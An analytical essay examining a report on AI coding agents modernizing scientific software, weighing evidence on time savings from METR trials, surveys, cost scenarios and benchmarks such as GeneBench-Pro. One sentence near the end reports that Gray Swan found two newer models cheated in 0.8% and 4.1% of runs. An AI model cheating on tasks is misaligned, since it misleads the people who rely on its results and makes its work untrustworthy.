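Running speed is the easiest to establish, because anyone can time two programs on the same input. The contributors ran nearly all the benchmarks themselves, often on a single dataset, but others can repeat them where the code is public. The size of a gain depends heavily on the comparison. RustQC's speedup, for example, ranges from about ninefold to 63-fold, depending on how the old tools are run and whether TIN is included.

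The contributors mostly rely on memory for the claim that agents help scientists build software faster. Bai and Ho estimate that the first bayesm rewrite took under five hours of human time. The MinosAI team worked for about a month, and the MHCflurry port took from late January to mid-March. No case study includes a log of working hours or a comparison group that did the same job without agents. Calendar time also doesn't measure effort, since a month at MinosAI could mean three people working full time or a few hours a week each.

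For several projects, time saved is hard to define. The STAR team never considered a manual rewrite practical, and Ewels calls rewriting all fifteen quality-control tools by hand "an enormous task". If nobody would have written RustQC without an agent, the gain is the program itself rather than hours saved. MHCflurry comes closest to a comparison, because people had previously tried to move it to PyTorch and given up. That is decent evidence that agents made the port feasible, although the earlier attempts may have failed partly because nobody had enough time.

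On the web page announcing the report, Li and colleagues write that better software is "freeing researchers to spend more time on discovery". No case study reports a scientific finding that the new software made possible. Bai and Ho's reproduction of the smartphone-coupon study comes closest, but that study's results were already known. It was early to expect findings, since MHCflurry 2.2.0 and RustQC had been out for only about four months.

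Faster coding does not necessarily lead to more useful results. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Demirer and colleagues found that developers using AI coding tools had smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits, the saved changes that make them up. More new applications appeared in software marketplaces, but total use did not rise correspondingly. If research software follows the same pattern, scientists could write much more code but get only a little more science done.

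### Selection and interests

Li and colleagues call their evidence "a narrow, selected cross-sectional view of current practice" and write that judgements of effort, time saved and economic advantage rest largely on contributors' impressions. They collected the cases after the work was done, so they could choose projects that had produced results.

The report gives no way to estimate how often such projects succeed. It could look much the same whether eight of ten teams had succeeded or eight of eighty. The failures it describes, such as Feldman's first port of MHCflurry and Ewels's short-lived attempts in 2025, come from people who later succeeded. A team that gave up for good would have had little reason to contribute.

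OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Codex, and its staff contributed to three of the eight case studies. Other contributors have interests too. MinosAI runs HelixForge as a service, and Ewels used the RustQC announcement to recommend Seqera's AI assistant and Nextflow, though RustQC is not an official Seqera product.

A single finished project still shows that something is possible, however many others failed, and anyone can install MHCflurry 2.2.0 and check its predictions. The accounts of errors are also more credible than the accounts of time saved, because reporting errors runs against the contributors' interests. Bai and Ho, for example, could have reported only the high correlation between their first HART rewrite and the original, but they also reported the failed coefficients. The cases are therefore useful for learning how agents go wrong and how a team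 can catch the errors, but they don't show how likely another laboratory's project is to succeed.

### What trials of developer speed found

A randomized trial by METR, which also had maintainers review AI-written patches, found that memory is a poor guide to time saved. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

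The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Other randomized trials have found the opposite, with gains of 21% to 56% according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). That study followed developers at one company for 28 months and measured their AI use from software records instead of relying on their memory. Becker and colleagues point out that the trial behind the 56% figure asked people to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data.

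METR tried to update its own result with newer tools. In *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*, METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten developers from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
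| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial does not establish a speedup by itself. METR also thinks the trial missed much of the benefit because of its design. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have discouraged others from joining. METR believes AI was speeding up developers by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

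These trials closely match the cyvcf2 case, where experienced people were maintaining a mature project they knew well, so any time Pedersen saved there is uncertain. The RustQC case is very different, because Ewels was new to Rust and still had a working beta after a weekend. Even if Ewels's recollection were off by 40 percentage points, the conclusion that the agent saved a great deal of programming would not change.

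Finishing tasks faster doesn't necessarily mean producing more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. A likely reason, according to METR, is that people use AI for less important tasks that it does quickly, such as making an interactive dashboard for a dataset. kuva's 60 plot types could be a scientific example if few people need most of them.

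Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may be unusually interested in AI.

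### Three estimates of savings

Li and colleagues turn time savings into hours and dollars in three scenarios, which they describe as illustrations of possible orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is correct in the two scenarios where they show it. The results depend on assumptions, and changing one in each scenario gives quite different numbers:

| Scenario | Published saving | Changed assumption | New saving |
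|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attempts to reuse software | 80–330 hours | Use the failure rate that goes with the repair time | 170–330 hours |
| A year of NumPy maintenance | 650 hours | Save 18% of a two-hour task | about 120 hours |
| A year of RNA quality control | 1.2–3.7 million CPU-hours | Leave out two tools that are off by default | 0.4–1.2 million CPU-hours |

**Failed installations.** Li and colleagues assume that, of 1,000 attempts to reuse research software, between 27.6% and 56% fail for good. If modernization prevented a quarter to a half of those failures, 69 to 280 more attempts would succeed. At 70 minutes each, this would save about 80 to 330 hours, worth $6,000 to $49,000 at $75 to $150 an hour. Their estimate of $0.6 million to $4.9 million for 100 packages holds only if there are 1,000 attempts at each package.

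The main assumption is the share of failures that agents could prevent, which none of the cases measures. The inputs also come from different studies. The 56% describes R scripts, while the 70 minutes is the average extra work on biological tools that failed to install at first. Those tools made up 57.1% of the tools in that study, and students later got many of them working. Using 57.1% throughout gives 170 to 330 hours, so the published range still holds, except that its lower end is higher.

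The estimate leaves out the cost of the modernization. At the low end of the published range, a project would pay for itself only if it took less than 80 hours of equally expensive labour. Pedersen doesn't say how many hours the cyvcf2 work took, so it can't be checked against this limit. For a package that only 100 people try to install, the limit would be 8 hours. But the estimate also leaves out the value of the analyses that people could now run, which might matter more than the time spent on installation.

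NumPy is the basic Python library for numerical work. In 2025 its developers merged 326 pull requests with "MAINT", for maintenance, in the title. Li and colleagues assume that an agent would save two hours of human work on each, or about 650 hours a year, worth $49,000 to $98,000.

The field report calls its assumption of two hours saved per change conservative, but two hours was the average length of an entire task in METR's first trial, which also covered mature open-source projects. If NumPy's changes take that long, saving two hours on each would mean eliminating all the work. Saving 18%, the better of METR's two later results, would give a total of about 120 hours, worth $9,000 to $18,000. Saving 4% would give 26 hours. Some of the 326 changes are probably automatic version updates, which carry the same label but don't take anyone two hours to write. The total could also be higher,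 since other maintenance has no such label and newer agents may save more time than METR measured.

**RNA quality control.** Researchers submitted about 1.2 million RNA sequencing runs to the European Nucleotide Archive, a public database, in 2025. Li and colleagues estimate that using RustQC for all of them would save 1.2 to 3.7 million CPU-hours, or one to three hours per run. RustQC saved more than 15 hours on its benchmark sample, but that sample had 186 million reads. They do not explain how they converted the benchmark result into the estimate. The two figures would be consistent if computing time rises in proportion to the number of reads and a typical run has 12 to 37 million reads.

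The estimated saving depends most on the assumption that everyone now runs all fifteen old tools. Without TIN and preseq, which the nf-core pipeline doesn't run by default, the saving falls by about two-thirds, to 0.4–1.2 million hours. Laboratories that use other pipelines may run even fewer of the tools. But other groups reanalyse many public datasets, which would raise the total.

### Elapsed time and CPU time

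The RNA estimate also mixes elapsed time, which is how long a user waits, with CPU time, which is the total time that processor cores spend working. A program that keeps four cores busy for an hour uses four CPU-hours. A program that runs for an hour but spends half of it waiting for the disk may use only half a CPU-hour.

In Seqera's benchmark, the 15 h 34 min for the old tools and the 14 min 54 s for RustQC are both sums of elapsed times. RustQC kept more than one core busy, so it used about 26 CPU-minutes, which is still small next to 15 hours. The old tools' CPU time is less certain because Seqera does not publish how many cores each one used. Ewels says many are single-threaded, so their CPU time may be fairly close to their elapsed time.

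A cloud provider usually charges for the cores a customer reserves, including idle ones. If a pipeline reserves six cores for a two-hour job that uses only one, the laboratory pays for 12 core-hours. The financial saving could therefore be larger than the saving in CPU time.

Even so, the total savings are modest. At 5 cents per CPU-hour, the published range comes to $60,000 to $185,000 a year for all the RNA datasets in the archive, or $20,000 to $60,000 without TIN and preseq. Ewels's month of corrections would cost about $12,000 to $24,000 at the hourly rates Li and colleagues use, assuming 160 hours. RustQC could pay for itself quickly if most laboratories adopted it, but shorter waits and fewer failed jobs are probably worth more to them than the savings on computing.

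### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports measurements of the company's own researchers, which at least come from usage records rather than memory. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Agents across the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

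This measure counts how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve. One agent running around the clock for each researcher would account for three agent-workdays a day by itself. The total would be the same if that agent spent the night on a faulty test, as HelixForge's agents might have with the strand-balance audit. OpenAI says overall research progress will probably increase more slowly than such measures.

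Some accounts cite the figure without the caution. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, presents the running time as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* repeats the figure in a discussion of why customers spend more as models improve.

OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, in cases where the result could be determined. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes still needed at least one human intervention. This agrees with most of the case studies, where agents did long stretches of work but people had to redirect them. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments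 per person than ever before, but they had more computing power too, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

### Benchmarks on long tasks and genomic data

Benchmarks don't rely on people's memory, because they give every agent the same tasks and score the results automatically. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, and by July 2026 the best agents solved more than half of them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, people write each task from scratch, so the solution should not be in a model's training data. The agent works in a closed environment without internet access, and a handwritten program checks how the finished code behaves, so any correct solution can pass. Each agent attempts the full set four times.

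FrontierSWE tests longer tasks, and by July no agent had fully completed one that required building from scratch. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a newer version that includes scientific computing and gives an agent up to 20 hours per task. It gives partial credit, scoring each attempt from 0 to 100% and averaging five attempts. That makes progress easier to see, but a score of 80% would not mean that a scientist could use the program. For example, rustar-aligner had about 90% parity when its agents got stuck, and the remaining 10% took much of the effort.

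In both benchmarks, somebody else has already written the tests and decided what counts as correct, which was a large part of the contributors' work. Ewels had to build the comparison for RustQC, and Bai and Ho had to discover that agreement between averages was not enough. A high score is good evidence that an agent can write the code once a reliable check exists, but it is weaker evidence that a project would accept the code, as METR's maintainer study showed.

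OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test of judgement in genomics and related fields. Each of its 129 problems gives the agent a messy dataset, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. The agent has to notice flaws in the data and choose a suitable analysis. OpenAI simulated all the data, so it knows the right answers and could check that plausible but mistaken analyses fail. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems.

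GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model when it ran the test in June, solved 28.7%, or 31.5% in its more expensive Pro mode. One reviewer thought most agents failed because they were not careful enough about problems in the data. This is a reason for caution about the claim on discovery, since an agent that can speed up a variant caller may still draw the wrong conclusion from its output.

OpenAI also uses the benchmark to argue for savings. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, which costs $4,000 to $8,000 at OpenAI's rate of $200 an hour, while the model costs several dollars. But GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were wrong about seven times out of ten. A laboratory with real data has no answer key and would have to pay someone to check which answers to trust, so the saving depends mostly on what it costs to have an expert check an analysis.

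### What newer models may have changed

The contributors used models of very different capability. Those named in the successful projects range from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.6. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly six times as many GeneBench-Pro problems as GPT-5.2, which implies a score of about 5% for GPT-5.2. In June, OpenAI expected that models might nearly solve the whole benchmark by the end of 2026.

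Models have improved considerably since July. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were well ahead of every model named in the case studies. They also seem fairly trustworthy on ordinary tasks, since Gray Swan found that they cheated in 0.8% and 4.1% of runs, respectively.

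The limits most likely to have eased are agents' problems with directing their own work during a long job, such as GPT-5.2's poor choice of priorities in the bayesm rewrite or the stalled search for layered bugs in rustar-aligner. The case studies may therefore understate what a team starting in December 2026 could do.

Better models may not raise a team's output by as much as their scores suggest, though. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues this in its title, and also points out that many comparisons between agents mix the effects of the model, the software around it and the people who use it. The same problem affects any comparison of MHCflurry's two ports.

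The time saved also becomes harder to measure as agents improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them, a problem METR's second trial had already encountered. Future projects could at least record their hours and keep the transcripts of their agents' sessions. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task in a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members. METR had only 34 known task times to check those estimates against. It also expects the method to overstate the overall benefit, because the transcripts leave out the work people still do without AI.
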